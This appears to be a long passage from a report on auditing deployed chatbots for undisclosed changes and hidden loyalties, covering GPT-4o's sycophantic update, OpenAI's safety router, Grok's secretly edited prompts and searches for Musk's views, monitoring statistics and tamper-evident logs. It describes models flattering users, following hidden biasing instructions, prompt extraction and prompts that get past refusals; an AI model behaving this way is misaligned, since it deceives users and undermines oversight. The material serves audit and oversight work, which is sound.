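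Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. A status notice that Willison (2025) linked to on September 9 gave the dates of two problems. The full explanation followed on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited what engineers could see of users' conversations.

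An auditor could easily have misread these faults. If the auditor had sent 400 prompts in early August, about three would have reached the wrong servers, too few to notice. In the worst hour, more than 60 would have. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong server, so one account could look badly degraded while another looked normal. On Google Cloud, which also sells access to Claude, the error affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests. A comparison between Google's service and Anthropic's own might therefore have shown a difference even though both offered the same model.

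Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check this claim against the company's server records, but it is plausible, since stray Thai characters don't reduce computing costs.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without announcing it, because it expected the change to be subtle. The update was deliberate, but OpenAI did not intend for it to make the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was "slightly off". The company went ahead because its other tests looked good, though none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy.

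Many users soon complained. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published a first statement on April 29, as VentureBeat (2025) reported, and a detailed account on May 2, a week after completing the rollout. In less than a week, ChatGPT had run the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again. An auditor who pooled answers from those days would have mixed these configurations together, and the results would not have described any one of them.

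According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt used during the update and compared it with the one used after the rollback, and he found changes that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI instead blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also edited the prompt to reduce the flattery, so some of the changes he found may have been part of the fix. Someone would have to run the same model with each prompt to know whether the differences matter.

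In September 2025, users discovered that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of conversations. OpenAI had partly disclosed this on September 2, when *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", would soon go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users published their discovery on September 27. The next day, Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system, in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. Turley described a broader trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics", and said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that ChatGPT did not otherwise notify users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the switching off.

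In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges using raw data that named the model that answered. A plain request to condense a reply went to GPT-5. A similar request that began with praise and called the chatbot "Nexus" went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. The labels are good evidence that the service switched models. Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable", but a single pair of prompts that differ in several ways can't show what triggered the switch. Lex also suspects that OpenAI came up with its justification afterwards, but the company's announcement came more than three weeks before the discovery.

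An audit endpoint connected directly to GPT-5 might have matched the app on accounting software but differed from it on grief, so it is worth checking whether mismatches cluster on one topic before treating them as a general difference. Explanations took between one day and six weeks in these cases, so an auditor should give a developer several weeks to reply.

### Monitoring a service over time

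An auditor who repeats the same test regularly can date a change and compare it with the developer's announcements. An early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also measured how much answers normally vary within one version. When GPT-3.5 was given the same opinion-poll questions twice, its answers differed on 2.8 percent of them in the March version and 7.0 percent in the June version. Between the two versions, 27 percent of its answers changed.

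Their most quoted result was that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had degraded the model, perhaps to save money. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, objected that all 500 test numbers were prime. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither could tell primes from composites.

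The current version of the study also includes 500 composites, and the drop remains, from 84 to 51 percent. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the critics had left out composites with small factors. About four-fifths of randomly chosen composites in this range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them much easier to recognise. The June version had also stopped writing out its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Chen and colleagues had shown that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it had lost an ability. One of them, Zaharia, confirmed that they were not accusing OpenAI of degrading it on purpose.

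Their programming test shows how a formatting change can look like a loss of skill. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the extra text, the June version's success rate was 70 percent, up from 52 percent for the earlier version.

A monitoring programme needs a fixed set of prompts and a time stamp on every answer. The auditor can mark announced changes on the same timeline, using records such as OpenAI's *Model release notes*, where the company announced on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. If the answers changed abruptly on that date, the removal would be an obvious candidate cause.

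Tracking the production service, the audit endpoint and an open-weight model on the auditor's own computer helps identify the cause of a mismatch. If all three seem to change at once, the auditor's software is probably at fault. If only the production service and the audit endpoint change, the developer has probably updated both. A change in production alone calls for the checks described above.

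Factories use control charts to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation, and auditors can do the same. Suppose an auditor sends 200 prompts a week and normally finds that 6 percent of the answers, or 12, differ from stored ones. The standard deviation is about 3.4 answers, and the usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, so 23 or more mismatches trigger an alarm. An unchanged service has about an 11 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year. If the mismatch rate jumps to 15 percent, the chance of an alarm in the first week is 93 percent.

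A rise to only 8 percent would take about 20 weeks on average to trigger that alarm. A cumulative chart would detect it sooner. Each week the auditor adds the number of mismatches minus 14 to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it turns negative. The 14 is halfway between the 12 mismatches expected normally and the 16 expected at 8 percent. With an alarm at a total of 14, the chart would detect the rise after about seven weeks.

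An average over all topics can hide a change in one of them. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score for seven traits did not move, even though self-interest clearly did. But testing each topic separately adds false alarms, as repeating the test every month does. Holm's method, which *API-TAIL* also uses, corrects for this. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5 percent divided by the number of tests, the second with 5 percent divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With five topics and p-values of 0.4, 1.2, 3, 20 and 60 percent, the first three limits are 1, 1.25 and 1.67 percent. The third p-value exceeds its limit, so only the topics with the two smallest p-values count as changed.

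Auditors should also test the model with reasoning on and off where the service allows it. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. It behaved indistinguishably from a model trained on sound advice when it reasoned before answering, but when it answered directly, it gave the well-behaved answer on self-interest 30 percentage points less often. He tested only one small reasoning model, but a monitor that always uses the default setting could miss the same kind of change in other models.

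Prompts become less useful with repetition, because a developer may recognise one that arrives every Monday or correct the service's answer to it. Replacing them all would prevent comparison with earlier weeks. The auditor could keep 100 of the 200 prompts fixed and replace 25 of the others each week, comparing the service's answers to the new prompts with the audit endpoint's answers from the same day. The auditor could also keep a reserve set, used once at the start and again only after an alarm or at the end of the year. If the answers to the reserve prompts have changed but those to the fixed prompts have not, the developer may have prepared for the fixed ones.

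### How to word the finding

| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "No difference detected above x" | A measured rate of normal disagreement, and enough prompts to rule out differences larger than x |
| "The endpoints answered differently" | A significant difference that recurs with new prompts, accounts and times |
| "The declared configuration does not explain the difference" | The same difference after running the audit endpoint with the declared system prompt, tools and settings |
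| "The service ran a different model or configuration from the one declared" | Evidence of what actually ran, such as a model fingerprint, server records or the developer's confirmation |
| "The service treated known auditors differently" | Different results for declared and undeclared accounts, with chance deciding which ones the auditor declared |
| "Deliberate substitution" | Evidence of knowledge and purpose, such as internal messages, testimony or code that singles out auditors |

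Auditors can set x by adapting Kaplan's equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 percent confidence interval. Suppose the audit endpoint and an ordinary account disagree on 7 percent of 400 prompts, and two ordinary accounts disagree on 6 percent of another 400. The difference is 1 percentage point, and the interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.9, so auditors can report "no difference detected above 4 percentage points". They should add that a developer could still have altered about 4 percent of its audit answers. They should also list the topics, accounts and dates tested, because the result provides little evidence about others.

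In the example with 15 percent disagreement, an auditor who has replicated the result can say that the endpoints answered differently. To say anything stronger, the auditor needs the declared configuration. If the developer refuses to provide it, the auditor can report only that the difference remains unexplained.

OpenAI's safety router shows why the strongest wording needs evidence of purpose as well as of which model ran. OpenAI deliberately gave users a different model from the one they had picked. But it had announced a narrower version of the system and gave a safety reason for it. An auditor could fairly write that OpenAI knowingly served a different model without adequate notice, but not that it meant to deceive anyone.

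A report of deliberate substitution should also state who was responsible, if the evidence shows it. An employee acting alone is a different finding from a company policy, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for one of Grok's changes in 2025. If the developer doesn't reply, the report should note that and base its wording on the other evidence, since the company may be silent on its lawyers' advice.

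## How outsiders found hidden changes to Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began behaving strangely several times in 2025, and ordinary users noticed before the company had explained anything. Grok has its own app and also replies publicly on X, the social network Musk owns, when someone tags its account. The people who caught these changes had no audit endpoint, so they asked Grok questions, read whatever reasoning it displayed and posted screenshots for others to check.

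### The line about misinformation

Over the weekend of February 22 and 23, 2025, users asked Grok 3 who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. With the "Think" setting on, they could see the model's reasoning, which mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Donald Trump or Musk. TechCrunch (2025) got the same result once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. X user Wyatt Walls posted the wording there: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to his post, which Latin Times reproduced, the line came from the part of Grok's prompt that returns search results.

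In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok revealed the instruction and, despite it, named Musk as "a notable contender". When Euronews repeated the question about a week later, Grok answered "Elon Musk" without hedging, which fits xAI's claim that it had removed the instruction.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line had existed. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone, that xAI removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. Outsiders could check that the line appeared and disappeared, but they had to take his word for who added it. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can read them. The Decoder (2025) noted that the prompt nevertheless contained an instruction not to display it. Babuschkin said this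 was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

### "White genocide" and the published prompts

For several hours on May 14, Grok's account on X brought up "white genocide", a supposed campaign to kill white South Africans, in reply to people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. When one user asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. This turned out to be roughly right, but the reply alone was weak evidence because chatbots often make up reasons for their own behaviour.

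xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's code review for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the established death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was to blame.

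xAI promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that keeps a dated history of every edit. According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were then among the few major AI companies to make their prompts public.

### Two failures in July

In early July xAI told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased, and users complained of a tilt to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The same week, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an outdated instruction, mistakenly included in the system prompt, that made the bot mirror the tone of the posts around it (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*).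 The company said that the faulty code had been live for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

The public repository failed its first serious test in this incident. In its explanation, xAI quoted a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Those prompts did contain a similar line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, which an outsider could easily have blamed instead.

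xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday, July 9. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving one. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch saw the same thing on several other controversial topics.

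Willison (2025), in *Grok*, gives the fullest account of a test. He paid $22.50 for an account and asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The display showed that Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", and answered "Israel". Willison also relayed a contrary example, where Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

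Willison doubted that the system prompt was responsible. When he asked, Grok returned its prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither directed it to look up Musk's views. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. When he changed the question to ask whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. This result fits his guess, since an instruction to follow Musk would probably have affected the answers to both wordings, but he describes only one run of the second.

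On July 15 xAI gave much the same explanation and treated the behaviour as an unintended fault. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Outsiders could confirm that Grok ran the searches, but not why. xAI's explanation matches the reasoning Grok displayed, and nothing in the prompt Willison obtained contradicts it. But users would have seen the same searches and the same prompt if xAI had deliberately rewarded the model in training for agreeing with its owner, and only such training would make this behavior a secret loyalty.

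### Praise for Musk

In November 2025 Grok began to praise Elon Musk extravagantly, rating him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. xAI deleted many of the posts. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, the praise had started within the couple of days before the article appeared. Musk's explanation implies that users had steered Grok into these answers and that Grok itself need not have changed.

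Users tested whether Grok favored Musk by sending the same prompts with another name, such as Bill Gates. Grok often responded far more critically, VentureBeat reported. A leading question should draw flattering answers about Gates as well as Musk, so wording alone doesn't explain the difference. But people post the funniest screenshots, and nobody published a count of all the answers. Someone repeating the test could write 20 questions, send each with Musk's name and with several others in new conversations, and report every result. Even if they found a clear preference for Musk, they couldn't tell when it began unless someone had saved answers from October.

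### Uploads and a false alarm in 2026

In July 2026 a security specialist who calls himself Cereblab recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, the company's programming tool, and found that it was copying users' entire code repositories, including their full edit history, to a cloud server. No chat could have revealed this. *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in one test the tool needed to send about 192 kilobytes to the model but uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, some 27,000 times as much. Cereblab had also planted a test password in a file, and he found it unmasked in the upload. Switching off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads.

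A few hours after Cereblab published this, the uploads stopped. The company's server had started sending a new setting, "disable_codebase_upload: true". The company had not released a new version of the tool or told users what it had changed. Musk later promised to delete the data, but outsiders can't verify the deletion. Cereblab could prove that the behaviour had changed because he had saved the earlier traffic.

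A shocking answer can occur without any change by the company. *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, then attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch". In prompt injection, a user or a web page supplies text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. An answer produced this way should not recur in a new conversation without that text.

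### Prompt, search or training

| Episode | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, misinformation | Prompt for search results | Text that users extracted, and xAI's confirmation |
| May 2025, "white genocide" | Prompt of the bot on X | Sudden start and end, and xAI's confirmation |
| July 2025, antisemitic posts | System prompt | xAI's statement, which the published prompts don't support |
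| July 2025, Musk's views | The model's own habits, acting through search | Visible searches, and a prompt that didn't ask for them |
| November 2025, praise | Unknown | Different answers when users changed the name |

A behaviour that appears and disappears within hours probably comes from a prompt or another setting, because retraining a model takes longer. The company could also have switched to an older model and back. The way a company fixes a behaviour doesn't reliably show what caused it. For example, xAI stopped Grok's searches for Musk's views by editing the prompt, although it said the prompt had not caused them.

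Web search can also bring a chatbot's past failures back into its answers. After the antisemitic posts, Grok 4 sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler" when asked, because it had no surname, searched the web and found the meme. Willison, in *xAI*, quotes the fix, a line in the prompt instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. An auditor who saw only the answer might have concluded that the July instruction had been restored.

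The most direct way to isolate the effects of search is to switch it off. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Parikh then repeated 30 races without search. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, but Grok declined to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three.

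Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from the model, while Grok's depended largely on its searches and sources. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why Grok searched more often for immigration and crime, and GPT for healthcare and abortion. The cause could be training or an unseen instruction.

The consumer apps at first declined to recommend anyone, but Parikh said simple prompts could get around this and produced largely the same recommendations, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

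Sometimes outsiders can't separate the causes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put questions about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July, using simulated users with different political identities. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34 percent of simulated strongly liberal users. The paper could not establish whether xAI intended the change. xAI has withdrawn Grok 3, so nobody can test it further.

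### Checking a published prompt

The prompts xAI posts on GitHub can differ from the ones Grok is using. In July 2025 xAI still updated the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate this. Until it does, an employee can forget to post an edit or leave one out on purpose. The repository also doesn't cover everything. xAI describes it as the prompts for the chat assistant and the bot on X, and the Convovo researchers found about 1,240 extra tokens, enough for perhaps 900 words of instructions, in every API request to Grok. They could neither read nor remove these tokens.

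Even a complete file doesn't show which prompt a particular user receives. The Grok 3 prompt in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) is a template that includes one passage only when search is on and another only when memory is on, so an auditor has to know an account's settings before comparing its prompt with the file.

The auditor can ask the chatbot for its prompt, as Willison did. Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) contains text that someone obtained from Grok on May 4, 2025, more than a week before xAI published its prompts on GitHub. The opening lines closely match the published file, and since Grok could not have copied them from GitHub, the match is good evidence that those lines were in use. An extraction from April 23 covers the same points under neat headings but reads like a paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of the prompt's exact wording.

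Extraction has become less reliable now that the prompts are public, because a model can find them by searching or may have learned them in training. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, seemed to refuse to show its prompt. One user did get a text out of it, but Willison considered that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt. The apparent refusal may also have been a display error. Outsiders can get more reliable results by switching search off, asking from several accounts in new conversations, and trusting only passages that come back word for word each time. A developer could still instruct the model to recite a false prompt.

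Auditors can also test whether individual lines of the prompt have any effect. The prompt from May 4 tells Grok to ask for confirmation before generating an image. If Grok produces images without asking, either that line is not in use or the model doesn't follow it. Auditors can also compare dates. If the searches for Musk's views had stopped on July 12, three days before xAI announced its fix, an auditor would know that the public history was late or incomplete. Auditors need to save every version to make these comparisons, because xAI can edit quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces several changes to the "Ask Grok" prompt from a single week.

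None of these checks would reveal an extra sentence that the developer had left out of the published file. For that, the auditor needs to compare the production service with a copy that runs only the published prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a suitable method, which works as follows:

1. Write a few general questions on a sensitive topic.
2. Collect several answers to each question under both prompts.
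3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Average the embeddings for each prompt and measure how similar the two averages are.
5. Run a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the difference.

With Grok 4's real system prompt, the method flagged all 37 altered versions and none of the 13 unaltered ones. Across all the experiments, which also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it missed 10 of 454 altered prompts and gave false alarms in 5 of 196 comparisons of identical prompts. Some of the altered prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention it, and the questions didn't mention it either.

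Kröger and Barkett controlled both prompts, but an auditor of Grok's app does not. The auditor could run the published prompt through the API, but the API adds its own hidden tokens and may use another version of the model, so a difference between the API and the app would not prove that the published prompt was false. A fair comparison needs an audit endpoint with the published prompt and nothing else. The hidden tokens are still worth monitoring, since APIs usually report how many tokens they charge for. If the number of hidden tokens rises from 1,240 to 1,275 overnight, someone has probably added hidden text.

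A correct prompt also doesn't show which model a product uses. In October 2026, Musk said a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

### What made the changes easy to find

Users noticed the May edit the same day and Grok 4's searches for Musk's views within two days of its release. They were this fast partly because there were so many of them. If a behaviour appears in 2 percent of answers, one tester who asks five times has a 90 percent chance of missing it, while 150 people who each ask once have a 95 percent chance that at least one of them sees it. How quickly users noticed the February change is less clear, because only xAI knows when the employee added the line.

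The changes were also easy to notice. Anyone could see that South African farmers had nothing to do with a question about baseball, and people who distrust Musk had an obvious reason to ask Grok about him. If the February instruction had been to prefer certain news sites, without naming anyone, Grok's displayed reasoning would have looked much less suspicious.

If a chatbot started recommending one accounting firm in 15 percent of answers instead of 10, every user would still get a plausible reply. An auditor would need nearly 700 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and few people save answers to a question they have no reason to worry about. The public cases are only the ones somebody caught, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed.

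The users relied on visible reasoning, prompts that Grok would repeat, and public replies, all of which xAI could withdraw. The company has already restricted the replies. Since March 2026, only paying subscribers have been able to question Grok in posts on X, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*. Most other chatbots answer in private, where a stray remark about South Africa reaches only one person, who may not report it.

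## Sampling real user traffic

An auditor can use private conversations as evidence if someone keeps a copy and agrees to share it. For example, the auditor can look at what real clinic managers asked about accounting software and which program the service recommended, instead of posing as a clinic manager.

Real traffic reflects how often users raise each topic, so the auditor can estimate how many people received a bad answer. Test prompts cover the topics the auditor thought of, in proportions the auditor chose. Real traffic also includes conversations of dozens of messages and long agent tasks. According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and other outside data, which an auditor would find hard to imitate.

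Real traffic also includes the people a secret loyalty might single out. Suppose a model gives bad advice only to reporters from one newspaper. An auditor who never thought of that newspaper won't write a prompt that triggers the behaviour, but the reporters' chats will contain it. If those chats make up only one in 100,000 conversations, though, a random sample of 3,000 has just a 3 percent chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then adjusting the estimates to account for this. But a chatbot company may not know which users are reporters, so the auditor might do better to ask the newspaper's staff for their chats.

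### Who holds the records

| Source | Who could tamper | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that the developer selects | The developer, by choosing, editing or inventing entries | Anything the developer prefers not to show |
| Logs from which the auditor draws at random | The developer, by changing the log before the draw | Conversations that the developer did not keep |
| Conversations that users donate | The donors, and whoever runs the collection | People who don't volunteer, and chats they consider too private |
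| Records of business customers | The customer, or the firm that built its software | The public chat app, and all other customers |
| Records of gateways | The gateway | Customers who buy directly from the developer |

Even an honest developer's choice of which conversations to include can affect what an audit finds. In their study of ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts on the Enterprise plan, API traffic, the programming tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They give privacy and technical reasons for some of these exclusions and warn that their results best represent the remaining traffic. Their sample would contain no evidence of a model being disloyal only to large companies.

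Drawing entries at random prevents the developer from choosing which ones the auditor sees, but the developer still supplies the log. If it removes the disloyal answers beforehand, the auditor won't find any, however many entries they draw.

WildChat is an early example of donation. The researchers ran a chat page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and apps, and recorded both sides of each conversation themselves, so OpenAI could not edit the records. But visitors were using the researchers' page rather than OpenAI's app. Sheahan and Carroll also found that about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

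Later studies mostly reuse WildChat's questions and discard the old answers, but the answers matter most to an auditor who wants to know what a service told people. Donors, like auditors, should save the answers during the conversation rather than rely on the developer's chat history. Donors can edit what they donate, so an auditor who receives one shocking chat should look for similar answers in chats from donors who don't know each other.

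A company that builds an app on a model's API can store every request and answer in its own database, which the developer cannot access. An audit could use these records without sending the model new requests. However, the company may have reasons to alter them, such as a billing dispute with the developer. IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, notes that when a lawyer uses software built on another firm's model, the software supplier controls how long the model provider keeps the data. The lawyer may therefore have no records to give an auditor.

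A gateway passes requests from many customers to many models through a single API, so its records would be convenient for comparing hosts that claim to offer the same model. But OpenRouter, a large gateway, does not keep prompts or answers covered by its zero-retention policy unless the customer chooses to store them or OpenRouter suspects child sexual abuse material. An auditor would have to recruit customers and ask them to turn on storage.

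### Committing to the log before the draw

A developer can make it much harder to doctor its own log by committing to the whole log before the auditor picks any entries. The procedure could work as follows:

1. The service writes an entry for every exchange, with the time, the messages, the answer, and the model build and system prompt that produced it.
2. At midnight, a program computes a hash of each entry. It then hashes these codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
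3. The developer publishes the final code and the number of entries.
4. Only now does the auditor choose entries, using random numbers that nobody could have known at midnight, such as the next national lottery draw.
5. The developer hands over the chosen entries, each with the codes needed to recompute the published one. In a log of a billion entries, that takes 30 codes per entry.
6. Users who saved their own conversations ask for the same proof that the log contains them.

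The program should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Without one, anybody who obtained the codes could guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

Once the final code is public, the developer can't alter an entry without the auditor noticing. It could still leave out the disloyal answers, or rewrite them, before midnight. The users' copies guard against this in the way that customers' receipts help a tax inspector check a shop's till roll. The chance that at least one receipt exposes an omission is

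1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of entries the developer left out and n is the number of receipts. If it left out 1 percent, 300 receipts expose it with a probability of 95 percent. If it left out 0.1 percent, the auditor needs about 3,000. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic for rare misbehaviour: in 100,000 conversations, they had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of anything that occurs in roughly 0.003 percent.

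The formula holds only if the receipts are independent and the developer can't tell who has them. If the 300 receipts came from only ten people and the developer deleted whole accounts, the chance of detection would drop from 95 to about 10 percent. If the developer recognised half of the 300 users, perhaps because they had installed a browser extension that saves chats, it could leave their entries alone, and the other 150 receipts would give a 78 percent chance of detection. If it deleted only the chats of one newspaper's reporters, none of whom kept a copy, receipts from everyone else would not reveal the deletion. The auditor can also get receipts from undeclared test accounts, which don't require trusting donors.

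A user could also forge a receipt to embarrass the company. The service could prevent this by digitally signing every answer it sends. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that browsers use to check websites' certificates, is a working precedent. Its logs are Merkle trees, and their operators sign a promise to include each certificate they accept.

Receipts don't reveal entries that the developer made up. If 10,000 of a million answers are disloyal, adding a million invented conversations with clean answers cuts the rate in the log from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. For the API, where customers pay by the amount of text, the auditor could compare the size of the log with the company's revenue, but this check doesn't work for free users because they pay nothing.

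No AI provider has publicly said that it commits to its conversation logs in this way. The hashing would take little compute, but a random draw means a stranger reads the private chats of people who may never have heard of the audit.

### Privacy and deleted records

WildChat's contributors agreed to have their chats published. The ChatGPT users in OpenAI's study had agreed only to let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and the company automatically removed account details and identifying information before analysing the chats. An outside auditor would need clearer permission than those users gave. Even people who agree to share their chats can't consent for the patients, relatives or colleagues mentioned in them.

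Redaction can also destroy the evidence. If a model misleads only the reporters of one newspaper, deleting the newspaper's name leaves the auditor with unexplained bad advice. An auditor who resends the redacted prompt may well get a good answer, because the trigger is gone. A better method is to replace each name with another of the same kind, then test the real names separately in invented conversations.

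Auditors could instead have the analysis done inside the developer's systems and receive only the results. Anthropic's Clio system, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading their chats. A model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a summary of each group that omits private details. Analysts see only these summaries, and only for groups above a minimum size.

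A system that reports only totals works well for learning how many people ask about accounting software. An auditor could also use it to count which firm the answers recommended. But the minimum group size that protects users would also hide a loyalty that affected 20 reporters. Because the developer controls both the conversations and the software that counts them, the auditor would still want to check some entries against a committed log.

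Auditors often have little traffic to sample. IARDC says that model providers typically keep data for 30 days by default and may agree to keep none, so an auditor who arrives in June to investigate complaints from March could find that the records have been deleted. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it does not keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. By contrast, Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since made plans to let customers with zero-retention agreements hold the records themselves or with certain cloud companies. The plan is meant to support safety monitoring, but auditors would also benefit because the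 records would no longer be on Anthropic's servers.

A developer may also keep only an unrepresentative part of its traffic. According to OpenRouter's documentation, from October 18, 2026, Google may keep prompts to models on its Vertex cloud service for up to 90 days if its safety software flags them, and by default keeps no others. A random sample of those records would represent only users whose prompts were flagged.

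Auditors can allow for log deletion by sampling entries every week, or by agreeing beforehand that the developer will keep, say, every ten-thousandth exchange from customers who consent. For customers with zero retention, the only possible source is the customers' own copies.

### Decoy credentials

Auditors usually have to trust a provider's claim that it has deleted its logs. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, found a way to test such claims from outside. From July to November 2026, he sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing bait, many of them through gateways. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes the bait as web links and login credentials that no legitimate system would use. Each link or credential appeared in only one request to one provider, so any attempt to use it showed that someone had read that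 prompt.

Thieves took hundreds of decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service from prompts sent to at least three hosting companies, tried some of them within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, adds that the provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model ran. Moore therefore concluded that the thieves were copying traffic at the entrance to the provider's systems.

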